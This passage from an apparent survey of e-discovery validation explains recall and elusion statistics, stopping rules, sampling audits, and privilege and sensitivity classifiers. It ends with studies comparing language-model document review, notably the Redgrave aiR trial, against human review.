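Recall also depends on the number of documents missed, which the lawyers calculate by multiplying elusion by the size of the unflagged pile. That pile is usually most of the collection, so a tiny uncertainty about elusion becomes a large uncertainty about the number missed. The earlier example, in which 5% elusion went with 55% recall, was a mild case of this problem.

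Ahmadia and colleagues also work through an example with much lower elusion. A party has 500,000 documents, and an early sample suggests that 2% of them, or 10,000, are responsive. The review marks 8,500 documents as responsive. Lawyers then sample 1,500 of the other 491,500 and find ten responsive ones, so estimated elusion is 0.67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35% to 1.2%. That corresponds to 3,290 missed documents, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%. A judge told only that elusion was below 1% could not tell whether the review had found 40% or 80% of the responsive documents.

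Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the figure of 10,000 responsive documents as exact. If the figure came from a sample of 1,500, the true number could be between about 6,800 and 14,000.

As in *Da Silva Moore*, the margin on recall depends on how many responsive documents the sample contains. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that lawyers often forget this when they quote 385 as the sample size for a five-point margin. At 2% richness, lawyers would have to label about 19,000 documents to find 385 responsive ones.

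### Intervals that are too narrow

An interval's coverage is the share of samples for which it contains the true value, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. The TREC Legal Track calculated its recall intervals with the normal approximation, which extends the interval the same distance on either side of the estimate. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine methods and found that the normal approximation's coverage was often too low.

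One reason is that sampling error can push estimated recall much further up than down. In Webber's example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. An assessor samples 100 documents from each set and expects to find three relevant ones among the unretrieved documents. If half of the retrieved sample is relevant, as expected, finding three gives the correct estimate of 25%. Finding five gives 17%, but finding one gives 50% and finding none gives 100%. These large overestimates raise the average estimate to 31%.

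The normal approximation does worst when the sample contains no relevant documents. Its margin of error is then zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the pile contains none. Webber found that even for a simple proportion estimated from 20 documents, the approximation's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time on average. They almost never contained it when the true proportion was close to zero, as it is when a good search has left few relevant documents in the pile.

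Webber noted that counting only the point estimate gives a party testing its own review a perverse incentive to use a small sample. A smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document, so it is more likely to produce an estimate of perfect recall.

Webber recommended estimating the two piles separately. For each pile, the method starts from a weak assumption, equivalent to having already seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one, and updates it with the sample. It then draws 40,000 plausible pairs of totals for the relevant documents in the two piles, calculates recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The method was accurate in every scenario Webber tried. But its 95% coverage is an average, so coverage will be lower for some collections. A party that wants to promise a court that recall is at least some figure needs a one-sided limit with a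 guaranteed maximum failure rate.

### Stopping at the first good result

Even a correct interval is misleading if a team tests repeatedly and stops when it likes the result. The problem is worst in TAR 2, because the review has no natural end. A common approach is to label a random sample in advance, set aside its relevant documents, track what share of them the review has found, and stop when that share reaches the target.

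Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) showed in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this rule falls short of its target on average. In the simplest case, every document in the collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. If the sample holds ten relevant documents, the team stops on finding the fifth, when it has found on average only about 45% of the collection. With 100 sampled documents, the average is about 49.5%. The rule falls short because the team checks its estimate repeatedly, so it tends to stop when the estimate happens to be too high.

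They solve this by deciding in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the review must find. Suppose the target is 80% recall and the sample contains *r* relevant documents. If the review had found just under 80% of all relevant documents, the number found from the sample would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *r* tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The required number, *j*, is the smallest that such a review would reach less than 5% of the time. Because *j* does not change during the review, the team can check as often as it likes.

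These are the numbers for 80% recall at 95% confidence. The last column assumes 2% richness.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Share of the sample | Documents to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 700 |
| 22 | 21 | 95% | 1,100 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 1,500 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 2,500 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 7,900 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 22,900 |

A small sample gives the same guarantee as a large one, but the team has to read further down the software's ranking to reach it. With a sample of 14 relevant documents, the team must find all 14, including the one ranked lowest. Lewis and colleagues simulated this rule on Reuters news stories, reviewed in batches of 200. For one category, the longest of 100 trials with a sample of 14 stopped after 759 of the 805 batches. For most categories, a larger sample substantially reduced the total review needed in the worst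 case. The exception was a category so rare, at 0.24% of the stories, that finding extra examples for the sample took more review than it saved.

The rule also gives lawyers a valid way to decide when to stop a TAR 2 review, which courts had lacked. In 2021 the model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division still covered only reviews with a separate training phase, which Lewis and colleagues attributed to the lack of a valid stopping rule. The only earlier valid rule they found was Cormack and Grossman's, which requires a review to continue until it has found all of ten randomly chosen relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman claimed 70% recall at 95% confidence, but the correct recall figure is slightly over 74%. However, one mislabelled document among the ten could keep reviewers reading almost to the end of the collection.

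Other researchers train software to decide when to stop reviewing. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) describes a neural network trained on collections whose relevant documents were already known and rewarded for stopping close to the target. It performed well against existing methods on six benchmark sets. This may save reading, but good results on past collections give no confidence level for the next one, so a party would still need to sample its own documents.

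### Why labels from the flagged pile are not enough

In a privilege review, lawyers often reread every document the screen flagged, since they have to log them anyway. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that this rereading, however careful, cannot certify anything about what the screen missed. The paper covers any filter that decides which items people will look at, and legal discovery is one of its examples.

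The proof compares two collections. In one, the screen is perfect, so none of the unflagged documents is privileged. In the other, the flagged documents are the same, but every unflagged document is privileged. A lawyer who reads only flagged documents sees the same thing in both cases and must reach the same conclusion. To be safe in the second case, that conclusion has to allow for every unflagged document being privileged.

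Good results on the documents a screen flags do not show that it misses few privileged ones. A screen built on lawyers' names could be right about every email it flags and miss every memo that passes on legal advice without naming a lawyer. Nobody expects all 96,000 released documents in the running example to be privileged, and a lawyer could reasonably argue from experience that a screen with good results on flagged documents probably misses few others, but that argument assumes what the test is supposed to check.

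### What a clean sample shows

The producing party in the running example withholds 4,000 flagged documents and releases the other 96,000. Suppose its lawyers have read all the flagged documents and know that 1,900 are privileged, but don't know that the 96,000 include another 100 privileged documents. Before the release, they draw a random sample of 2,400 unflagged documents and find none that are privileged.

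Each escaped document has a 2.5% chance (2,400 in 96,000) of being in the sample. If *m* documents have escaped, the chance that the sample misses them all is about 0.975 to the power *m*, which drops to 5% when *m* is about 120. The lawyers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 120 privileged documents escaped. Recall is then at least 1,900 ÷ 2,020, or about 94%.

The *rule of three* is a quick way to approximate this calculation. After a clean sample of *n* documents, the true rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.125%, or 120 documents in 96,000.

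Finding even one or two privileged documents weakens the claim considerably. The last column below gives the chance of each result if 100 documents have escaped.

| Privileged documents in the sample | Best estimate of escapes | Upper limit on escapes | Recall is at least | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 94% | 8% |
| 1 | 40 | 190 | 91% | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 250 | 88% | 26% |
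| 3 | 120 | 310 | 86% | 22% |

True recall in the example is 95%, so the claim in every row is correct, though some claims are much weaker than the screen's performance would justify. The table also shows that the lawyers can find no privileged documents in a sample even when the release contains some. With 100 escapes, this would happen about 8% of the time.

The recall figures depend on knowing that the screen caught 1,900 privileged documents. If the lawyers had only sampled the flagged pile, they could use Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method, which calculates a lower limit for the documents caught and an upper limit for those missed, and divides the 5% risk of error between the two. If they read 400 of the 4,000 flagged documents and found 190 privileged, they could claim that the screen caught at least about 1,710 and, after a clean sample of 2,400 unflagged documents, that it missed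 at most about 145. The guaranteed recall would fall from 94% to about 92%.

### The cost of ruling out the last few

To rule out *m* or more escapes at 95% confidence, the lawyers need a clean sample of about:

n = N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a minimum that applies to any method. A method that wrongly passes a bad screen at most 5% of the time, and almost always passes a perfect one, must on average read at least 0.95 × N₀ ÷ *m* unflagged documents, where N₀ is the total number of unflagged documents, here 96,000. This holds even if the method chooses each document based on the ones it has already read, and even if it also reads every flagged document.

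If someone hides *m* privileged documents at random in a pile of N₀, a lawyer who reads *T* documents from the pile has at most a *mT* ÷ N₀ chance of finding any. If the lawyer finds none, the pile looks exactly as it would after a perfect screen, so the screen passes. To keep wrong passes rare, *T* has to be on the order of N₀ ÷ *m*.

| Escapes ruled out | Clean sample needed | Minimum for any method, on average |
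|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 2,800 | 910 |
| 50 or more | 5,600 | 1,800 |
| 10 or more | 25,000 | 9,100 |
| Even one | 91,000 | 91,000 |

A cleverer design could therefore save at most about two-thirds of the reading, and none when the aim is to rule out even a single escape. At the $5 a document that MSL expected to pay in *Da Silva Moore*, the first row would cost about $14,000, the third $125,000 and the last $455,000, compared with $480,000 for reading all 96,000 documents. A litigant with a Rule 502(d) order might well settle for the first row, but someone who cannot tolerate any escape has to read nearly everything.

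The larger samples are also harder to pass. A screen that let only five privileged documents through would fail the 25,000-document test more than three times in four, because the sample would include at least one of the five. The lawyers could remove that document, but they would have to test again before claiming to have ruled out ten escapes.

### Fixing the process before opening the sample

All these guarantees require the lawyers to settle the screen and the sampling plan before they see any label from the sample. Suppose they find three privileged emails among the 2,400, notice that all three went to the same outside patent lawyer, and add that lawyer's name to the screen. The new screen is probably better, but it misses nothing in the same sample only because the lawyers built it to catch those three emails. Recalculating from that sample would lower the limit from 310 escapes to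 120, even though no one had looked at another document.

The lawyers can still use the sample to improve the screen, but they need a fresh sample to certify the result. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply this rule even when the lawyers learn only whether the screen passed, since that tells them something about where the misses are. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly advise that in TAR 1, a control set may no longer give an unbiased measure of the final result once a team has used it to decide whether to keep training.

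Fresh samples don't fully solve the problem if the team repeats the test until it passes. Lawyers commonly sample the unread pile, add any responsive documents they find to the training set, resume the review and sample again. Lewis and colleagues criticise this practice because it has the same bias as stopping at the first good estimate. Suppose that 150 privileged documents have escaped and that each repair removes only the few that the sample exposed. A single sample of 2,400 would be clean, meaning it contained no privileged documents, about 2% of the time. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one clean sample is about 13%. A party that reported only the clean sample would wrongly claim, with 95% confidence, that no more than 120 documents had escaped.

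One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the rounds before starting. A team that plans five rounds can accept a 1% risk in each. To reach the same limit of 120 escapes, it needs about 3,650 clean labels per round instead of 2,400. A judge who receives a validation report should therefore ask how many earlier samples failed.

A team can compare several versions of a screen on one sample if it chooses the versions beforehand. Suppose it has three cut-off scores, each flagging more documents than the last. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the team can test them in order, starting with the one that flags the most, and stop at the first that misses the target. The last cut-off to pass keeps the full 95% confidence. The order matters because a team that started with the one that flags the fewest and moved up to the next until one passed would again be giving itself several chances.

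The calculations also assume that the person labelling the sample recognises every privileged document in it. If that person catches only 80% of them, the limit of 120 escapes rises to 150 (120 ÷ 0.8). It is harder to establish how often lawyers recognise privileged documents, but tests of language models against human reviewers have produced some evidence.

Lawyers can find escapes efficiently by reading the documents most likely to be privileged, such as unflagged emails that scored just below the cut-off, but this barely lowers the upper limit on how many remain. Suppose they read the 6,000 riskiest of the 96,000 documents and then find no escapes in a random sample of 2,400 from the other 90,000. They may have caught most of the 100 escapes, yet the upper limit falls only from about 120 to about 112, because it has to hold wherever the remaining escapes are.

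## Classifiers for privileged and sensitive material, 2010 to 2024

If a lawyer finds no privileged documents in a sample of unflagged ones, that result is only as reliable as the lawyer's judgement, and lawyers find privilege harder to recognise than responsiveness. This is one reason they kept reading documents for privilege long after courts had accepted software for responsiveness. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, by Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, gives two others. Responsiveness review has already reduced the number of documents, so reading the rest costs less, and releasing a privileged document can harm the producing party more than any error in that review.

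### What the words leave out

Gabriel, Paskach and Sharpe (2013) show what they call a simple privileged email in *The Challenge and Promise of Predictive Coding for Privilege*, a presentation from the accounting firm KPMG. In October 2001 someone at a law firm wrote to four Enron employees about a permit dispute with an environmental regulator. Most of the message concerns emission limits and how many hours a year a facility may burn diesel. The word "advice" never appears. The email is privileged because a law firm is telling its client how it plans to answer the regulator. The same sentences would not be privileged if one engineer had sent them to another.

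The email contains the phrase "privileged and confidential" in a notice at the bottom. Gabriel and colleagues do not treat that phrase as an indicator of privilege, because law firms attach such notices to almost everything they send.

Privilege depends more on the people involved than on the wording, but a list of lawyers' names isn't enough to identify it, because an in-house lawyer may be giving business advice. Copying in an outsider usually destroys confidentiality, unless the outsider is, for example, a co-defendant who has signed a joint-defence agreement. The effect of disclosure also differs between attorney–client privilege and work product. A signed contract does not become privileged because a client emails it to a lawyer, though a draft with the lawyer's comments may be. Software that reviews one document at a time is unlikely to tell these cases apart.

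Keyword lists also fail through simple omissions. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) describes a matter in which a trained model found more than 100 privileged documents that a carefully checked keyword list had missed because it lacked a law firm's name.

Privileged documents are also rare. Gabriel and colleagues put average richness at 2.7% across 51 matters.

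### The TREC privilege task

In 2010 the TREC Legal Track added privilege to its Interactive task, with a senior lawyer again serving as Topic Authority. Teams had to search 455,449 distinct Enron messages and find every one that a party could withhold, whether or not it was responsive. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, reports the results.

Only two teams took part. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, working with the company Backstop, submitted four sets of results, two targeting messages that were actually privileged and two targeting a broader class of "potentially privileged" messages. In each pair, only one set took account of the links between emails and their attachments. The review company Integreon submitted one set.

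| Submission | Messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary–Backstop, broad | 54,927 | 71.5% | 26.4% |
| Cleary–Backstop, broad | 42,560 | 63.3% | 30.2% |
| Cleary–Backstop, narrow | 13,737 | 27.1% | 40.2% |
| Cleary–Backstop, narrow | 12,554 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Integreon | 2,961 | 7.2% | 49.4% |

The organisers estimated that 20,176 messages, or 4.4%, were privileged. Flagging messages broadly clearly helped, but the best submission still missed about 5,750 privileged messages. If Enron had released everything that submission left unflagged, the disclosure rate would have been about 1.4%, which is poor by the standard that Grossman later gave the court in the McDermott case. However, the scores don't show the best that software could do, because the teams did little preparation. Cleary and Backstop reported spending 12.5 hours on preparation and reading 1,500 documents,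 and Integreon read 25.

The labels behind these scores are less reliable than the scores suggest. A professional review firm labelled 703 of the sampled messages twice, and the two labels agreed 87% of the time. But of the 146 messages labelled "privileged" at least once, only 55 received that label both times, an overlap of 38%. On the lobbying request in the same exercise, a different firm had an overlap of 61%.

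The Topic Authority then rechecked some labels without seeing the original ones. The rechecked messages included 40 that neither team had flagged and the reviewers had called not privileged, and the Topic Authority reversed two of those labels. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. But there were 398,233 unflagged messages, and a 5% error rate among them would mean nearly 20,000 more privileged messages, which would roughly halve every recall figure in the table. Cormack and colleagues corrected only the rechecked messages and did not project the errors onto the rest.

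In 2014, the test collection from the TREC 2010 Legal Track was still the only public one for testing privilege classifiers, according to *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection*, by Vinjumur, Oard and Paik.

### Tests on closed cases

Law firms and vendors could test classifiers on their own clients' documents, as KPMG did with two closed Canadian cases. Its software started from documents a review team had marked privileged. Scripts removed addresses and standard notices, the software picked out passages that seemed typical of privileged text, and experts corrected its selections before it retrained.

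Of the 1,737 documents, 494 were privileged. The original manual review had found 48% of these, and the software found 90%. Precision was similar, at 39% for manual review and 42% for the software. After an adjustment that removed 85 of the documents manual review had missed, manual recall rose to 58% and the software's stayed at 90%.

Gabriel and colleagues call the results encouraging, which is fair for recall. The test's weakness is that 28% of its documents were privileged, about ten times the usual share. The software wrongly flagged half of the documents that were not privileged (616 of 1,243), against 30% for the manual review. If 2.7% of a 100,000-document collection were privileged, the software would flag about 50,600 documents at the same error rates to catch 2,430 privileged ones. Precision would be about 5%, and a lawyer would still have to read half the collection.

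*An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review* (2021) noted that little research had yet been published on predictive coding for privilege.

### Whose labels to train on

Senior lawyers' time is expensive, so it matters whether a classifier needs their labels. Vinjumur, in *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*, used the TREC labels to find out. The unit was the email with its attachments, called a family. Vinjumur set aside 252 families with the Topic Authority's labels as a test set, drawn so as to undo the bias in how families had reached the Topic Authority. The training sets, of 279 families each, were:

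- families that had gone to the Topic Authority, with the Topic Authority's labels
- the same families with the ordinary reviewers' labels
- other families that had not gone to the Topic Authority, with the ordinary reviewers' labels

For each set Vinjumur trained one classifier on who wrote to whom, one on the words and one on both.

The cheap labels on ordinary documents gave the best results with all three kinds of classifier. Expert labels beat ordinary labels on the same families only when the classifier used both people and words, where recall rose significantly. Vinjumur's explanation is that families reached the Topic Authority mostly because a team had appealed or the reviewers had disagreed, so they were the hardest cases or ones a team stood to gain from, and were unrepresentative as training data. The test set was small and the margins of error wide, so the finding is suggestive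 at best. It does support having junior reviewers label ordinary documents for training and the senior lawyer label the random sample for testing.

The classifier based on people also could not always identify them correctly, because one lawyer might appear under several addresses and spellings. The program that matched these variants was correct about 83% of the time.

Software can also help a lawyer who reads every document. In *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, Vinjumur (2018) had lawyers review emails for privilege with and without automatic notes on details such as people's roles and words that might indicate privilege. The notes improved recall significantly, and information about the people involved was particularly useful. Review took just as long with the notes as without them.

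### When a look is worth the money

*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) proposes a way to choose which documents lawyers read when software can't be trusted with every document and reading them all is too expensive. Lawyers would read a document only when the reading is expected to save more than it costs.

Take a document already known to be responsive. The classifier gives a probability *p* that it is privileged. Releasing it unread risks *M*, the cost of a missed privileged document, and withholding it unread risks *W*, the cost of a needless withholding. The software would choose whichever is cheaper, so the expected cost of not reading is:

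the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *W*

A lawyer should read the document if that figure is more than the cost of a look.

Oard and colleagues asked three e-discovery experts to estimate the dollar costs of review and its errors, each with a real case in mind. The first expert estimated $600 for missing a privileged document, $150 for withholding a document needlessly and $5 for reviewing a document.

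| Probability of privilege | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3 | $149 | Release unread |
| 5% | $30 | $143 | Read |
| 60% | $360 | $60 | Read |
| 98% | $588 | $3 | Withhold unread |

With these values, a lawyer reads every document whose probability of being privileged is between about 0.8% and 97%. The lower limit is $5 ÷ $600. A lawyer would therefore read a document with a 2% chance of being privileged, although a classifier that picked the more likely label would release it.

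The third expert's values give a very different result. The expert put the cost of missing a privileged document at $1,000 and the cost of needlessly withholding a document at only $1. Since reading a document costs $5, withholding it is always cheaper. The rule therefore sends nothing to the lawyers and withholds every responsive document with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being privileged. This is rational for the producing party but bad for the requesting party, whose loss counts in the calculation only to the extent that it might lead to a sanction or a dispute.

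The full method applies the rule first to responsiveness, with junior reviewers at $1 a document, and then to privilege. No public collection had the same documents labeled for both, so Oard and colleagues tested the method on 199,328 Reuters news stories, using 120 pairs of news topics to stand in for responsiveness and privilege. With the first expert's values, relying on the classifiers alone typically cost 29% more than the method, and having people read everything cost more than three times as much. With the second expert's values, the classifiers alone cost only 2% more.

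These savings are probably overestimated, because the simulation assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, and the TREC reviewers clearly made some. The earlier paper by Oard and colleagues shows how to account for human errors by comparing the expected cost of the software's decision with that of the lawyer's decision. It also suggests reading a little further down the list than the formula requires, to allow for anything the model leaves out.

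The harder requirement is that the probabilities be accurate. Among documents that the software scores at 0.5%, about one in 200 should be privileged. In *Leveraging the Transductive Nature of e-Discovery in Cost-Sensitive Technology-Assisted Review*, a follow-up to the method, Molinari stresses how heavily it depends on these estimates. Checking them requires labeling many documents. By the rule of three, finding no privileged documents in a sample of about 360 low-scoring ones shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.83% are privileged. If the true rate were 0.5%, a sample that size would usually contain at least one privileged document.

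Since 2024, new tests of privilege screening have mostly used language models. The cost rule also works for these models, as long as their answers can be converted into reliable probabilities.

### Government records

Governments face the same problem when they release records. British departments must check records for sensitive material, such as personal information or matters that could damage foreign relations, before transferring them to the National Archives for public use. Mistaken disclosure is harder to repair here than in a lawsuit, because no judge can order the public to return a document.

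In 2016 the National Archives reported that e-discovery software could help departments select records and review them for sensitivity. Graham McDonald, Craig Macdonald and Iadh Ounis, at the University of Glasgow, built classifiers for sensitivity review and in 2020 published a study of how predictions affect reviewers. Participants judged real government documents with no help, with a simulated medium-quality classifier, or with perfect predictions. The medium-quality classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.7, meaning that its success rates on sensitive and non-sensitive documents averaged 70%. With it, the reviewers' balanced accuracy rose by 38% and their speed by 72%. The gain in speed conflicts with Vinjumur's result for privilege. One likely reason is that Vinjumur's notes gave lawyers more to consider, while the Glasgow reviewers received a suggested answer.

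Some of this work has since turned to search engines that must find relevant documents without showing sensitive ones. In 2024 Jack McKechnie and McDonald released a test collection for such engines, based on Enron emails. An engine of this kind would let the public search an archive that nobody had reviewed in full, so readers would see any sensitive documents it missed.

The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold records under the deliberative process privilege, which protects the internal advice and drafts that come before a decision. In 2020, Jason Baron, Mahmoud Sayed and Douglas Oard built a public test collection for this exemption and trained classifiers on it. The classifiers handled even difficult cases reasonably well when the same reviewer had labelled both the training and the test documents. They did worse when the reviewer, the official whose files were reviewed,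 or the subject changed. An agency that trains on one office's past decisions can't assume that the results will carry over to another office. By 2023, Baron, Oard and Nathaniel Rollings were trying ChatGPT on the same exemption.

### Health records and a legal certificate

Unlike all of these, health records are covered by a law that defines when someone may treat them as safe to share. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-information law, does not restrict de-identified data and provides two ways to de-identify it.

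The safe harbor method requires the holder to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most dates more exact than a year, and locations smaller than a state, though the first three digits of some postcodes can stay. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

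The alternative is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. The US health department's 2012 guidance sets no number for "very small" and requires no particular degree.

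Safe harbor allows no percentage of missed names, so software that removes 99% of them from doctors' notes does not meet it, and the guidance applies the same standard to free text as to database fields. Under expert determination, the expert can accept some leftover errors after weighing what they reveal, who will receive the data and what else that person could look up. A validation sample can better support this kind of finding, though the finding also depends on the expert's judgement and on the recipient.

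Software has become good at removing identifying details. In a 2014 competition on patients' clinical notes, reported by Amber Stubbs, Christopher Kotfila and Özlem Uzuner, three of ten teams had F1 scores above 0.90. In 2025 Isabella Wiest and colleagues published tests, on 250 clinical letters, of language models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The best model removed more than 98% of the identifying characters. It is hard to judge the risk to patients from a per-character figure, though, because the remaining characters could be full names in a few letters or stray digits in many, which would identify no one.

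## Language models as reviewers: the evidence, 2023 to 2026

The cost rule that Oard and colleagues proposed requires a probability of privilege for every document. Language models used in review usually return one of a few categories and a written explanation instead. Since 2023, law firms, vendors and academics have compared these models with human reviewers, mostly on responsiveness and hardly ever on privilege.

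### Written instructions in place of training labels

A TAR program scores every document, so a party that wants higher recall can lower the cut-off score and review more documents. Generative AI review replaces the training labels with written instructions. In Relativity's aiR for Review, lawyers fill in a form covering the background of the case, the people and organisations involved, unusual terms and the criteria for responsiveness.

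The tool then labels each document highly relevant, relevant, borderline, not relevant or junk, and gives a separate code to documents that it failed to process. The party can count the borderline documents as responsive or leave them out, but it has little other control over the trade-off between recall and precision.

Changing the instructions or the model calls for a new test. In the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), Ahmadia and colleagues add that an unchanged tool can give slightly different labels on a second run, though they consider it more consistent than a team of people. They suggest testing the instructions on a random sample of about 1,000 documents before paying for the full run, if richness is adequate. They also warn that the model's written reasons may lead reviewers to rely on it too much.

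### An early test in a live lawsuit

In 2024 Relativity, which was developing its product, and the consultancy Redgrave Data tried the method during a real case. They gave GPT-4 the manual that senior lawyers had written for the contract reviewers, without its sections on privilege and personal information (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, *Beyond the Bar*). Measured against the senior lawyers' labels, GPT-4 had an estimated recall of 96% and precision of 60%, compared with 55% and 91% for the contract reviewers.

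The human recall figure is less reliable than it looks, because the senior lawyers labelled only 547 documents and could see both the reviewers' decisions and GPT-4's output as they did so. In 90 cases, the reviewers had rejected a document that GPT-4 had flagged, and the lawyers called 38 of these documents responsive. Under the sampling design, each of the 38 stands for about 600 documents, so together they account for about 23,000 of the estimated 24,000 responsive documents that the reviewers missed. If GPT-4's output led the lawyers to wrongly call just ten of the 38 responsive, the reviewers' true recall would be about 62%.

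Some vendors have used an existing human review as the answer key. This has the opposite bias, because the tool is marked wrong whenever it correctly codes a document that the reviewer got wrong. *Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025), from HaystackID, which sells review services, scored Relativity's tool this way on about 30,000 documents and acknowledged that the human review was imperfect.

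### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave, which specialises in e-discovery and data law, published a comparison with a better answer key. Robert Keeling and three colleagues used 45,004 of the drug maker Mallinckrodt's documents from a public archive of opioid-industry records. A document was responsive only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An email that only discussed opioid sales was not responsive.

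Redgrave's lawyers ran aiR on the whole collection. Separately, a team of 24 people did a conventional managed review with Relativity's TAR 2 software, Active Learning, which queued 34,409 documents for them to read. An expert who had not seen aiR's output then labelled a simple random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection and found 73 responsive.

| | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
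| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of work | 18 | 1,123 |

In the sample, aiR flagged about 224 documents, including 64 of the 73 responsive ones. The managed review marked about 120 as responsive, including 47 of the 73. The recall intervals do not overlap, so the gap in recall is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Cormack and Grossman give the intervals, and Keeling's *Results Are In* gives the elusion rates and hours.

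The saving in hours depends on whether people read the documents aiR flags before producing them. Scaled up to the whole collection, aiR flagged about 10,000 documents, and some 7,200 of those were not responsive by the expert's standard, so a party might not want to hand over the flagged documents unread. Reading all 10,000 at the managed review's pace of 31 to 40 documents an hour would take another 250 to 330 hours and reduce the saving from 98% to roughly 70% or 75%.

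Several participants have a commercial interest in the result. Relativity sells both tools. Its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* offers the study as a download and calls it independent, without saying who paid for it. Keeling's own summary appeared on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi, which hosted the documents and ran the managed review, sells AI-assisted review. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) says that its reviewers did not know they were part of a study, a sensible precaution. Redgrave also gave its data to outside researchers, who could then check the work.

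### How a check reported 100% recall

The managed review had passed its own check with a perfect score. Active Learning reported 100% recall for the same review that the expert's sample put at 64%. The calculation behind the 100% runs as follows:

1. Reviewers label the documents that the software queues. One marked not responsive drops out of the production, and the software learns from that label, so a reviewer's mistake can push similar documents down the ranking.
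2. When the team stops reading, the unread documents, 10,595 in this case, become the discard pile.
3. The team samples the discard pile. Here the sample held no responsive documents.
4. The software takes the number of documents that reviewers marked responsive and divides it by that number plus the estimated number in the discard pile. If the estimate for the discard pile is zero, the answer is 100%, however badly the reviewers did.

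By Cormack and Grossman's figures, 71 of the 73 responsive documents in the expert's sample had reached the reviewers and two were in the discard pile. The reviewers marked 47 of the 71 as responsive and rejected the other 24. The software's check drew only on the discard pile, so it could not detect those 24.

A larger sample of the discard pile would not have helped. In the whole collection, the reviewers marked about 5,400 documents responsive, and the discard pile held about 90 more that the expert would have accepted. Even with an exact count of those 90, the formula would have given a recall of 98%. It also counts every document the reviewers marked responsive as a success, although the expert would have rejected about three in five.

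*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, cites a 2024 study by Grossman, Cormack and three others that found the same problem in 169,000 documents from a real review. In five comparisons, the check on the discard pile overstated recall by 16 to 36 points. In the worst, it put recall at 91% when the actual figure was 55%. The article's writer, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, and Grossman, who designed the main alternative, both have a stake in the argument, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. The three-group sample in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol avoids the problem because it includes documents that reviewers rejected.

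Redgrave's paper, as quoted by ACEDS, attributes the 64% to the reviewers, the vendor's quality control and the calibration process together, not to the algorithm. The Cimplifi team's 32% overlap with the expert was normal for professional reviewers, so the 24 rejected documents don't show that the team was careless. A typical team can have a gap this large, and a party that samples only its discard pile will not detect it.

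### Ten changed answers

After finishing the blind labelling, the Redgrave expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked not responsive but aiR had flagged. This time he could see aiR's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten of the documents to responsive and another six to borderline.

Keeling thinks the tool helped the expert find ten responsive documents he had overlooked. The expert stood by most of his decisions, so he was not simply deferring to the software. If Keeling is right, the sample held 83 responsive documents, and the expert missed 12% of them on his first pass.

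Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, a critique published by the trade outlet Legal IT Insider, argues that the same facts fit another explanation, that aiR may simply have persuaded the expert. Nobody more senior checked whether the ten new answers were right, so the study can't show whether aiR's reasons were sound or only convincing. The expert also saw no reasons for rejecting the documents he had accepted, so he had no opportunity to change his mind about those.

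A third possibility is that he would have changed some answers anyway. Experts who label the same documents twice often disagree with themselves, as Cormack and Grossman's list of overlaps showed, and the study had no comparison group of documents that he reread without the reasons. A second expert could have labelled the 151 documents blind in about five hours at the managed review's pace, which would have done much to settle the question.

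The ten documents would barely change the main result. Adding them would raise aiR's recall to 89%, since it had flagged all ten, and put the managed review's between 57% and 69%. Redgrave was right to base its main figures on the blind labels, because adding only documents that aiR had flagged could never have lowered aiR's recall.

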